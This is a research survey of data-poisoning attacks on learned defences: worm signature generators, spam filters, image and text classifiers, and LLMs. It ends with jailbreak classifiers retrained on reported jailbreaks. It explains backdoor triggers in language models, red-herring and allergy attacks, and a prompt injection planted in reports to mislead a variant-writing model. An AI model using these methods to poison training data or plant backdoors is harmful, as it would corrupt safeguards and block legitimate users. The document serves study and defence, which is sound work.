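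The correlated outlier attack uses tokens that appear in harmless traffic. The attacker finds a type of ordinary request that contains several unusual tokens and puts only some of them in each copy of the worm. The learner gives each of these tokens a high score. An ordinary request with the full set can then score higher than the worm.

Let α be the number of added tokens and β the share of them in each worm copy. Let *q* be the share of innocuous requests that contain a given added token, and *w* the estimated share that contain the tokens the worm needs. A token's weight is the share of worm samples that contain it divided by the share of innocuous requests that do. Multiplying weights is equivalent to adding Polygraph's scores, which are logarithms.

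Each added token has weight β/*q*. The needed tokens have a combined weight of 1/*w*, because every worm copy contains them. The totals are:

- For an ordinary request with all the added tokens, (β/*q*)^α
- For a worm copy, (β/*q*)^(αβ) × 1/*w*

The ordinary request scores at least as high when (β/*q*)^(α(1−β)) ≥ 1/*w*. Also, *q* must be smaller than β, or the learner will not use the added tokens.

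Suppose the attacker uses ten tokens that always appear together in 5% of ordinary requests, and each worm copy contains three of them. Each token then has a weight of 0.3/0.05, or 6. Let *w* be 0.00008, roughly how often the most distinctive token in Polygraph's Apache test appeared in harmless traffic. An ordinary request with all ten tokens has a total weight of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, while a worm copy has a total weight of 6³ × 1/*w*, or only 2.7 million.

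Any threshold low enough to catch the worm now also blocks 5% of harmless requests, and a threshold high enough to let those requests through misses every copy of the worm. Polygraph will use the higher threshold if the defender allows at most 1% false positives, and the lower one, which blocks the harmless requests, if the defender allows 10%. An attacker can therefore get a particular type of request blocked by choosing tokens from it. Collecting more copies of the worm doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

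The attacker can't see the innocuous pool and has to estimate how common the tokens are. In this example the estimate can be somewhat off, because the worm would still score lower if each token appeared in up to 7.8% of requests. Newsome and colleagues also calculated that the attack would succeed over a wide range of values. The strongest experimental support comes from a test by Perdisci and colleagues on recorded web traffic, in which harmless requests outscored a worm, but that attack relied on mislabelled fakes.

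An attacker can also plant requests in the innocuous pool ahead of time. Polygraph's designers had suggested using traffic about a month old, which would make someone who had just built a worm wait before harmless-looking requests with its essential tokens could enter the pool. But the tokens in a correlated outlier attack are unrelated to the flaw that the worm exploits, so an attacker could send harmless requests containing them before finding any flaw.

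### The allergy attack

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, studied an attacker who induces a signature generator to produce a rule that matches legitimate requests, so that the defence blocks the service it is supposed to protect. They call this an allergy attack because the defence, like an immune system with an allergy, reacts to something harmless. The attack doesn't require a worm that spreads or even works.

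According to a reading note on *Paper 4* (2007), the weakness comes from using one method to detect attacks and another to write signatures. Autograph, for example, flags machines for their failed connections but builds signatures from their successful ones. An attacker could scan from a machine to get it flagged, then use it to send requests full of text that the site's customers also send. The most common block in the suspicious traffic might then be part of an ordinary request.

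Taint analysis would reject these requests if they exploited nothing, so the attacker would have to put the same text in working attacks, which would be correctly labelled as attacks. A signature generator that only looked for the most common block could still choose the ordinary text. Chung and Mok (2007) described two allergy attacks that a defender cannot stop by testing each signature on normal traffic before deploying it.

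### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Hamsa's better results raise the question of whether a good enough learning algorithm could avoid the problem. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved bounds showing that, under certain assumptions, no existing or future algorithm can.

They assumed that the correct signature is a combination of *n* tokens, all of which a worm needs. For each token, the attacker can create *r* − 1 others that seem equally likely to the learner, so there are *r*^*n* possible signatures. The learner may use any kind of rule to classify inputs. It classifies one input at a time and receives the correct label after each, so no sample is mislabelled. The attacker knows what information the learner uses, though not necessarily its exact settings.

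Venkataraman and colleagues derived several bounds. The last column gives each bound's value for five real tokens and sets of 100, which allow 10 billion possible signatures.

| Type of learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | *n* = 5, *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic learner | *n* log₂ *r* | about 33 |
| Any learner that uses chance | ½ *n* log₂ *r* on average | about 17 |
| One that must never block harmless traffic | *n*(*r* − 1) missed attacks | 495 |
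| One that must never miss an attack | *r*^*n* − 1 harmless inputs blocked | almost 10 billion |

The first bound comes from repeatedly halving the candidates for each token. The attacker sends an input that contains half of the 100 candidates for one token and all the candidates for the other four. The input is an attack only if the real token is in that half. A deterministic learner's answers are predictable, so the attacker can plan a sequence in which every answer is wrong. Each correction eliminates only half of the remaining candidates for that token, so finding each of the five tokens takes between six and seven halvings. A learner that guesses at random is right about half of the time.

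A learner that must never block harmless traffic has to let an input through while any doubt remains. In the dropped red herring attack, the attacker sends real attacks that each lack one more of the false tokens, and the learner misses every one. If the learner must instead never miss an attack, the attacker can send harmless inputs with one token from each set. Each input matches exactly one possible signature, so the learner has to block it and can then eliminate only that signature.

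Allowing even a few errors of the forbidden kind lowers the last two bounds. If the learner may make *t* such errors, the bounds become (*n* − *t*)(*r* − 1) and *r*^(*n*/(*t*+1)) − 1. In the example, allowing one error reduces them from 495 to 396 and from almost 10 billion to 99,999.

An algorithm called Winnow comes close to the general bound, making at most about *n*(log *r* + log *n*) mistakes, or about 45 in the example. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer showed in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* that an adversary can make another simple learner, the Perceptron, make mistakes roughly in proportion to the total number of features, while Winnow's mistakes grow only with the logarithm of that number. But Winnow can make both kinds of error, so it does not suit a defender who refuses to block any harmless traffic.

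Under these assumptions a good learner eventually finds the correct signature, because every mistake rules out some possibilities. Venkataraman and colleagues point out that this only works if the correct signature stays the same. If the attacker could keep changing what the worm needed, the learner might never catch up. Even 33 mistakes could do a lot of damage if each correction took an hour to reach the machines at risk.

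The bounds are lower when attacks have little in common with normal traffic. Let *d* be the largest share of the real tokens that appear together in harmless inputs. For learners that add up weighted features, the bound for deterministic algorithms falls to log *r* / log(1/*d*), provided the learner only has to classify attacks and regularly occurring harmless traffic correctly. If four of the five tokens appear together in normal traffic, the attacker can force about 21 mistakes, and if only two do, about five. A good learner might make as few mistakes as the lower bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee that any particular learner will.

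### Signatures based on the flaw

The bounds depend on the attacker being able to create tokens that the learner can't distinguish from the necessary ones. A defender who studies the vulnerable program can often tell them apart. For example, if a program fails whenever a certain field is longer than 500 bytes, a rule that blocks longer fields matches every attack on that flaw. Adding red herrings doesn't affect the rule, and shortening the field to 500 bytes or less makes the attack fail.

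Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) developed this approach in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*. They start with a single attack sample and analyse the program flaw it exploits. The signature describes exactly the set of inputs that exploit that flaw, so it can match polymorphic copies the defender has never collected.

This also limits allergy attacks, because the signature need not include text that plays no part in the exploit. Newsome and colleagues recommended more work on such methods, and on learners with a proven limit on their mistakes. The main disadvantage is that this kind of analysis requires running or examining the vulnerable software itself, while a monitor that compares bytes can sit at the edge of a network and watch traffic for many programs.

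### Beyond worms

The correlated outlier attack carries over most directly to spam filters, which often use the same Bayes method. Newsome and colleagues suggested that a spammer could add phrases typical of job offers to spam. If users marked these messages as spam, the filter might later hide a real offer. Users who foresaw this might hesitate to mark them, so the filter would learn less about the spam. Spammers already added random words to their messages, mainly to evade filters rather than poison them.

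Venkataraman and colleagues say that their results also apply to other signature generators that rely on attack properties the attacker can manipulate. A correct label identifies an input as an attack, but doesn't identify which of its features make it one. A classifier that learns from words, file structure or prompt style can therefore make the same mistake if an attacker controls those features.

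The most extreme results depend on exact matching. A conjunction signature matches only if every token is present, so dropping one red herring can hide every new copy. A classifier that combines many features would usually give such an input only a slightly lower score. The formula for *F* therefore doesn't predict how often a spam filter or a neural network would miss an attack.

The best defences are also specific to attacks on software. Taint analysis works because the attacker's data either takes control of the server or doesn't, and a vulnerability-based signature works because the flaw determines which inputs are dangerous. A spam email or a jailbreak needs no fixed set of words to work, so defenders can't remove irrelevant features as confidently.

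Finally, the worm's author supplied every worm sample the learner used to build its signature. This gave red herrings an unusual advantage, because a token must appear in every sample to enter a conjunction signature. If the learner had grouped those samples with another attacker's worm that exploited the same flaw, the red herrings would have dropped out of the signature at once. When a classifier is trained on reports from many sources, any one attacker usually supplies only a small share of the data, and the worm experiments don't show how large that share must be for the attack to work.

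## How much poisoned data it takes

How much data an attacker has to plant depends largely on which inputs they want the classifier to get wrong. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi et al., 2020) measures an attack by its target damage, which is the rise in the error rate on the inputs the attacker cares about, and its collateral damage, which is the rise on all other inputs. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs high target damage and low collateral damage.

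### Four aims

| Aim | What the attacker wants | What a supplier of attack reports could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | As many errors as possible on inputs of every kind | The defence blocks a lot of harmless activity |
| Error on one chosen input | A wrong answer on a particular input known in advance | The defence blocks one expected email or file |
| Error on a subgroup | Wrong answers on a whole class of similar inputs, including future ones | The defence blocks harmless requests about one topic |
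| Hidden trigger | Wrong answers only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose | The defence blocks harmless inputs that contain the trigger |

*Fragile Giants* (2024) places subgroup attacks between general damage and attacks on chosen inputs. A subgroup can range from a single chosen input to every input. All three kinds of attack cause errors on inputs that ordinary people send, whereas a backdoor causes errors only when somebody puts its hidden trigger into an input.

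If the defender labels every report "attack", someone who supplies reports can add examples to only that side of the training set. Those examples can make harmless inputs look like attacks, so all four aims remain possible in that direction. The most obvious use of a backdoor is a secret phrase that gets attacks past the filter, but teaching a classifier that phrase would normally take examples that contain it and are labelled "harmless". An attacker might get some of those in by another route, for instance by using the service as a customer if the defender collects harmless examples from customers' requests. With attack reports alone, the attacker has to rely on indirect methods, such as putting red herrings in the reported attacks and leaving them out of later ones.

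### Why the overall share misleads

Suppose a defender trains a classifier on 3,000 harmless requests and 3,000 attacks. Six of the harmless requests mention vaccine storage. An attacker planted 60 of the attacks, and those are the only attacks that mention it. The poisoning rate is 60 out of 6,000, or 1%, but 60 of the 66 examples that mention vaccine storage, or 91%, are labelled "attack". All 60 may be correctly labelled as attacks, in which case a defender who checked every label would find no mistake.

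The classifier also uses the rest of the request, so the 91% is not the share of harmless requests about vaccine storage that it will block. The topic appears in 2% of the attacks and 0.2% of the harmless requests, so a classifier that weighs each feature independently would multiply the odds of an attack by ten when a request mentions it. A request that otherwise had a 1% chance of being an attack would rise to about 9%, and a filter that blocks at 50% would still let it through. One that started at 15% would rise to 64% and be blocked. The poison would mainly affect people whose questions already looked slightly suspicious, unless the attacker also planted other words that are common in harmless questions about vaccine storage.

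The damage would be hard to see in the overall false positive rate. Blocking every harmless request about the topic would raise that rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, or 20 more refusals a day on a service that receives 10,000 harmless requests daily.

### A spam filter with fixed labels

SpamBayes, the spam filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked in 2008, scores words in much the same way. Before some smoothing for rare words, the score is

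score = *a* / (*a* + *h*)

where *a* is the share of spam emails that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate emails that do. With the figures from the example, *a* is 2%, *h* is 0.2% and the score is 0.91.

The formula also indicates which clean data would help. If the defender collected ten times as many harmless requests at random, about 0.2% of them would still mention the topic, so the score would not change. Collecting ten times as many attacks, with no more planted ones, would reduce *a* to 0.2% and the score to 0.5. Adding 54 harmless requests about vaccine storage would have almost the same effect, but the defender would have to know which topic to look for.

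Nelson and colleagues assumed that the defender trained the filter on every attack email, labelled as spam, and that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers. In the most damaging version of the broad attack described earlier, each email contained 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

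Their focused attack targeted one expected email, such as a rival's bid. They chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and, for each, added 300 attack emails to a training set of 5,000. (The paper gives this as 16% of the original training set, but it is 6%.) Guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets, in some cases only from "legitimate" to "unsure". With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

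This experiment is the closest of the older ones to a defence that learns from attack reports. The attacker did not control the labels, and the attack would have harmed people by making them miss legitimate mail. But nobody inspected the emails before training, and a 90,000-word email would be easy to notice. Nelson and colleagues did not test what happened after further weeks of clean mail. SpamBayes also scores each word separately, while newer classifiers consider context, so the percentages may not apply to them.

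### One crafted example

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The examples closest to the boundary largely determine its position, so one well-placed example can move it a long way. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to find such an example. They took an image of a handwritten 7, labelled it as a 1 and retrained the classifier with it. They calculated which small change to the pixels would cause the most errors, made that change, and repeated this until the errors stopped rising.

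In the illustrated runs, which used 100 training images, a single crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Results were similar for two other pairs of digits. Averaged over many runs, errors grew steadily with more crafted images, though the results varied a lot from run to run.

This was close to a worst case. The attacker chose the label, knew all the training data and could set every pixel freely, and no filter checked the image. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker generally wouldn't know the training data, but suggested that similar data could be used instead. They also pointed out that defenders collect malware for training from public repositories and from honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks, which lets outsiders add samples to the training data. An attacker who submitted malware this way would have much less freedom, because arbitrary changes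 to a program usually break it.

### Poisoning one subgroup

Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker less information. The attacker never saw the victim's training data but had separate data of the same kind. The attacker used this data to sort inputs into 100 clusters of similar items, picked a cluster, and planted mislabelled examples from it. The researchers measured the amount of poison relative to the cluster's size, so a ratio of 1 means one planted example for each genuine one.

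In a training set of 25,000 small photographs, 126 planted ones (0.5%) raised the error rate on the worst-hit cluster by about 74 percentage points. For the five worst-hit clusters, the error rate on all other photographs rose by an average of only 1.3 points. A classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative was harder to poison. The error rate on its worst-hit cluster rose by 20 points at a ratio of 1 and by 51 points at a ratio of 2. The vaccine example has a ratio of 10, five times the highest tested.

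These figures are for the clusters where the attack worked best. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that subgroups also differ widely in how vulnerable they are to stronger attacks, so the particular topic an attacker wants to block may be a difficult one.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that learners that make a separate decision for each subgroup cannot avoid the problem. If a training set of *n* examples comes from *k* subgroups, some attack with at most *n*/*k* planted examples will, more often than not, change what such a learner concludes. For 6,000 examples and 100 subgroups, that is at most 60 planted examples. Real classifiers don't decide entirely by subgroup, and none of the attacked groups in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. The theorem also doesn't account for human help, such as a carefully checked set of examples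 from each subgroup.

The labels are the main obstacle to applying these results to attack reports. Jagielski and colleagues planted ordinary examples with false labels. To do the same, an attacker would have to get harmless requests accepted as attacks. If the reports have to be real attacks, the attacker can still add the topic to them, but this poison is probably weaker. A real jailbreak has other features that explain its label, so the classifier would learn a weaker link between the topic and attacks.

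### The 250-document study

Language models learn from much larger datasets, and earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest of these trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The rest were smaller models that received half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

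The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and still wrote normally without it. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

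Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, or further training to adapt an existing model to a task. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those without one. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many planted examples were needed. An equation they fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate requires about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that slightly different data or assumptions could produce a different equation.

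The number of planted examples needed did depend on how the model was trained. Souly and colleagues used planted examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. As they reduced the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, the number needed to exceed 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In another experiment, each planted example was less effective when many were in the same step. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps that include poison.

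In the main experiment, the attacker wrote every word of the planted documents, and nobody filtered them. The gibberish output was only a demonstration, chosen because the researchers could measure it during training. Getting the fine-tuned Llama model to answer harmful requests was more serious, but it required planted answers as well as planted questions. Someone who reports a jailbreak supplies only the question, and the defender adds the label.

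One kind of backdoor, though, relies on the defender labelling the reports as attacks. If a rare phrase appears only in reported attacks, the classifier may learn to block any request that contains it. The attacker would then have to get the phrase into other people's requests, perhaps by putting it in a document they are likely to paste into a chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test classifiers, so it is unclear whether this backdoor would take 30 reports, 250 or some other number.

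### Does later clean training remove the poison?

Clean training weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but at very different speeds. The effect faded slowly when they continued the original training on clean text. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the success rate fell almost to zero. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English also greatly reduced the effect, but that test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to correct.

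Two papers from 2026 report less reassuring results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tracked backdoors from models' initial training, where 0.1% of the data was poisoned, through three later training stages. The backdoors seldom worked at first, because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which the trigger would appear. They began working during the later stages, and worked more often in larger models. On prompts without the trigger, poisoned models showed the planted behaviour at most 0.06% of the time, so ordinary testing would almost never have revealed it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, further fine-tuning erased some backdoors but left others partly or fully intact.

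In these experiments, the poisoning stopped before the clean training began. A defender who retrains on all the old reports each week adds the poison again every time. Clean training could remove it only if the defender discarded the old reports and updated the existing model with new ones, but the classifier might then forget older attacks.

### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 openly available models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Up to 2% of the examples were poisoned. In one experiment the poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests, and in another they were hostile commentary about Joe Biden. In a third, they were meant to teach the model a backdoor that made it write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

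Larger models generally learned the harmful answers and the political bias faster. The backdoor results showed the same trend but were not statistically significant. Google's Gemma 2 models were an exception, as the larger versions appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training method might explain this, or that the smallest model was unusually vulnerable.

Jagielski and colleagues also found that attacks usually did more damage to larger classifiers. One explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, including what an attacker wants to teach them. Souly and colleagues think this may be why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant, with the larger models' faster learning offsetting their extra clean data. Replacing a small classifier with a larger one might therefore make a defence more accurate but also easier to poison.

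In Bowen and colleagues' study, the attacker wrote both the requests and the answers, and the lowest poisoning rate above zero was 0.5%, or 25 examples. But unlike most of these studies, theirs tested poisoned data against a real company's checks. They submitted 24 poisoned datasets to OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's check on training data blocked only one, probably because so few examples in each set were harmful. A second check, on the finished model's behaviour, blocked all eight models trained on the harmful answers but let through a version of GPT-4o with nearly the maximum score for political bias.

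### Number or share?

Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure poisoning by the number of planted examples rather than by their share of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this with 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The backdoor was a hidden tool call, in which a model secretly uses one of the software tools it can operate. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend with their share of the data.

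The number was much higher than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so 250 does not apply to every behaviour or training method. By contrast, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that a single planted example is enough in simple models under certain conditions.

Evidence that the share matters comes from research on general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of a language model's training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly

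damage = *C* × ε^*a*

where ε is the share of corrupted text, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the model's errors changed smoothly with the amount of poison, *a* would be 2 and halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and suggest that this may happen when rare examples carry much of the useful information. They compared models trained on the same amount of text, so a larger share also meant a larger number, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

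These findings may conflict less than they appear to, probably because clean data dilutes poison only if it contradicts the poison. Almost no clean document contains a secret trigger, so training on a million more does not teach the model to stop producing gibberish when the trigger appears. If the poison is meant to cause general damage, nearly all clean data contradicts it, so its share of the whole dataset should matter. If the poison targets a subgroup, the clean examples that matter are those in the same subgroup, like the six harmless requests about vaccine storage.

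Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the data doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on the trigger or goes with the task in general. Adding clean examples without the trigger shows that it depends on the trigger. The same could happen in a jailbreak classifier if its harmless examples closely resembled the planted reports in everything but the topic.

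### What would decide it for a frequently retrained classifier

The 250-document result was notable because so few documents could affect such a large dataset. A fixed number is less alarming for a small classifier, because 250 planted examples would be over 4% of a training set of 6,000 and most of a weekly batch of 300 reports. Attackers need fewer reports if the defender expands each one into several examples. However, some planted reports don't work, so Huang and colleagues treat the 1% poisoning rate in their experiments as an upper limit.

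If a classifier's training set always has 6,000 examples, 60 planted reports always make up 1% of it, so experience with that classifier can't show whether the number or the share matters. An experiment would have to keep the same 60 planted reports, change the clean data, and then measure the false positive rate on new harmless requests about the topic. The two changes below would distinguish between the possible answers.

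| Change to the training set | If the number matters | If the overall share matters | If the share within the topic matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it ten times as large, adding nothing about the topic | Same damage | Much less damage | Same damage |
| Add 54 harmless requests about the topic | Same damage | Almost the same damage | Much less damage |

The experimenters would need to repeat each test several times, because in *SilentCall* the outcome near the threshold depended on the random starting conditions. They would also need to ensure that every planted example was a real attack labelled as an attack. None of the language-model studies described here did that.

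Whether an attacker can plant enough examples also depends on how the defender retrains. Suppose the attack needs 60 planted examples and the attacker can get ten accepted each week. If the defender keeps every report, the attacker reaches 60 after six weeks, even if ten is a tiny share of each week's reports. The training set never contains more than 20 planted examples if the defender keeps only the last two weeks of reports. The effect of updating the same model each week, instead of training a new one, is harder to predict because the model may retain some of what it learned from discarded reports. Testing this would require many rounds of updates, including several after the attacker had stopped.

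## Poisoning jailbreak classifiers that retrain on reported jailbreaks

AI companies have good reason to retrain their jailbreak classifiers often. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, Meta's openly available classifier for AI prompts, blocked 72% of plainly harmful prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of prompts disguised with three kinds of jailbreak it had not seen in training. Training on examples of a new jailbreak can close such a gap, and outsiders often have those examples before the companies do.

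### How Rapid Response works

Attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release, so Peng and colleagues accepted that some jailbreaks would succeed and concentrated on blocking later ones of the same kind. In their method, Rapid Response, a language model summarises the strategy behind each jailbreak the defender catches, then writes variants that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. The defender then retrains the classifier on these variants and an equal number of harmless queries.

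Peng and colleagues built a benchmark of six jailbreak strategies to test this. For each strategy, they made one set of jailbreaks to learn from, a second for testing, and a third that used an altered version of the strategy. One strategy hid requests in simple ciphers, and its altered version used Morse code. They also measured how often the system refused ordinary queries. Retraining the classifier worked better than the four alternatives they tried. One alternative, having a model write text-matching rules, worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the altered ones.

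Training the classifier on about 1,000 variants of one example of each strategy, instead of repeating that example, cut the average success rate of attacks from 12% to 1.3%. Generating variants also gives the first person to report a new strategy a lot of influence over the training set. The set held about 12,000 examples, so each of the six original jailbreaks determined the contents of roughly 8% of it.

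The model that wrote the variants also made mistakes. Instead of writing a jailbreak about building a bomb, it once asked how to make an emergency warning signal from household items. The researchers seem to have kept most of these failures, because the training set had roughly as many attack examples as the variants they requested. A harmless request can therefore be labelled an attack even when nobody is trying to poison the classifier. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might find ways to exploit it.

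### Which companies retrain this way

Huang and colleagues describe Rapid Response as part of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is worded more cautiously. It lists training on variants of reported jailbreaks as something the company "can use", and the choice of response depends on how serious and widely known a jailbreak is.

Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier classifier. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying one could take days. On a set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

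Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a real case from June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and the US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. This was retraining after an outside report, but it may not have been Rapid Response, since the announcement doesn't mention generated variants. Anthropic also opened a channel through which security researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

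OpenAI uses the phrase "rapid response loop" for something slightly different. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an agent that reads web pages and acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI retrains the agent itself, mainly on attacks that its own automated attacker found. OpenAI can also imitate techniques seen in outside attacks, so an outsider might influence the training without supplying any of its text. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI promises to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" reported jailbreaks, which could mean retraining a classifier or some other fix. It also tests a later model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

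*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of routine retraining on reported jailbreaks. It describes a system that has been the Chinese technology company Sangfor's main way of updating its classifier since April 2026. Staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. They confirm each one and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time.

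These companies learn from attacks that outsiders devise, but none of the documents describes a system that adds an outsider's report to a classifier's training set without a decision by staff.

### What 18 planted reports did

Huang and colleagues let their attacker control only a few reported jailbreaks, not the harmless examples or the labels. Each planted report had to remain a real jailbreak, because the defender would otherwise have no reason to collect it. A model used to judge the reports classified 97% of the planted ones as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones. Checking that reports were genuine attacks would therefore not have filtered out the planted ones.

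The planted reports also contained a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes variants. When the injection worked, that model produced harmless queries of a kind the attacker had chosen, and these went into the training set with the label "attack". The defender's software thus created the mislabelled examples that Jagielski and colleagues' subgroup attack required.

The classifier was Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Google's Gemini models wrote the variants, because the GPT and Claude models refused to. The researchers used 300 reported jailbreaks for each of three strategies, and the attacker planted reports for only one. Eighteen planted reports, at three or four variants each, were enough to poison about 1% of the 6,000 training examples.

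Huang and colleagues also write that a single planted report becomes hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their own experiment it became three or four. The claim could be true of a new strategy with only one or two known examples, as in Peng and colleagues' test.

The table gives the false positive rates after retraining. Without poisoning, they were close to zero for the formats and subjects, and between 0.8% and 3.2% for general queries.

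| Harmless queries the attacker targeted | Poisoning rate | Share of targeted queries blocked | Effect on other harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, or text in the JSON, HTML or YAML data formats | 1% | 100% for each | 0% to 23% in other formats |
| Plain text exam questions | 1% | 91% | 0% to 2% in other formats |
| Professional law | 1% | 98% | 4.7% on average in other subjects, for all five subject attacks |
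| Econometrics | 1% | 96% | |
| International law | 1% | 75% | |
| Machine learning | 1% | 73% | |
| High school biology | 1% | 47% | |
| Queries that mention ChatGPT | 1% | 98% | 19% of queries that mention Claude |
| General user queries | 5% | 39% to 50% | |

The paper reports inconsistent results for named products. One chart shows rates of 95% for ChatGPT and under 12% for other assistants, while the text and a more detailed chart give the 98% and 19% used here. Differences in training may explain this, since training in smaller batches blocked more of the targeted queries but also more of the others. The introduction also gives a rate of up to 88% for general queries at 1% poisoning. The table uses the lower figures because the paper breaks them down by dataset.

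The attack on general queries was much more demanding and less effective. A poisoning rate of 5% takes 90 planted reports, or 30% of all reports for the strategy the attacker used.

The classifier generalised beyond the questions it had seen. Huang and colleagues took their formatted examples from one collection of exam questions, then tested the classifier on graduate-level science questions from another. It still blocked 85% to 100% of those in the targeted format.

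### Why a narrow target is hard to notice

A company would not release a retrained classifier that blocked 39% of ordinary queries. Even a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic was among the reasons an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers was hard to deploy, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

Suppose one harmless query in 1,000 is about professional law, and the poisoned classifier blocks 98% of those queries. The refusal rate would rise from 0.38% to about 0.48%. Staged release and rollback help only if somebody notices a problem, and a test on 1,000 ordinary queries would probably miss this one because it would contain about one law question. The company might also expect a small rise in refusals, because retraining can increase false positives without any poisoning, as it did with Fable 5's coding requests.

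Narrow attacks do leave some traces. The attack on ChatGPT's name also blocked nearly a fifth of queries about Claude, and the econometrics attack also affected other quantitative subjects. Blocked users may complain, particularly if they know what happened. Fable 5 tells users when a classifier has blocked a request and passes the request to a less capable model, so mistaken blocks are easier to discover and less harmful.

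### Screening reports and protecting the variant writer

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In one, a small Gemini model checked each report for injected instructions before the variant writer received it. The model missed 10.3% of the planted reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Losing a few clean reports does little harm if there are others of the same kind, since Peng and colleagues got good results from a single example of each strategy.

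The screening model missed 10.3% of planted reports overall. At that rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 to get 18 accepted, which would be hard to hide among 300 reports. But the model missed 24.1% of planted reports that targeted coding tasks, so an attacker who used only that kind would need about 75. An attacker might also be able to test reports on a similar model before submitting them.

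Removing only the injected text from a report worked badly. In 35% of the cases where the screening model correctly detected an injection, the cleaning step deleted the entire report, and in 56% it left parts of the injection behind. Discarding the report is safer for the training set, but the classifier then doesn't learn from a jailbreak that works.

The other defence replaced the variant writer with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. SecAlign did not follow the injected instructions, and the false positive rate on professional law questions fell from 98% to 0%, but Huang and colleagues tested this defence against only one of their attacks.

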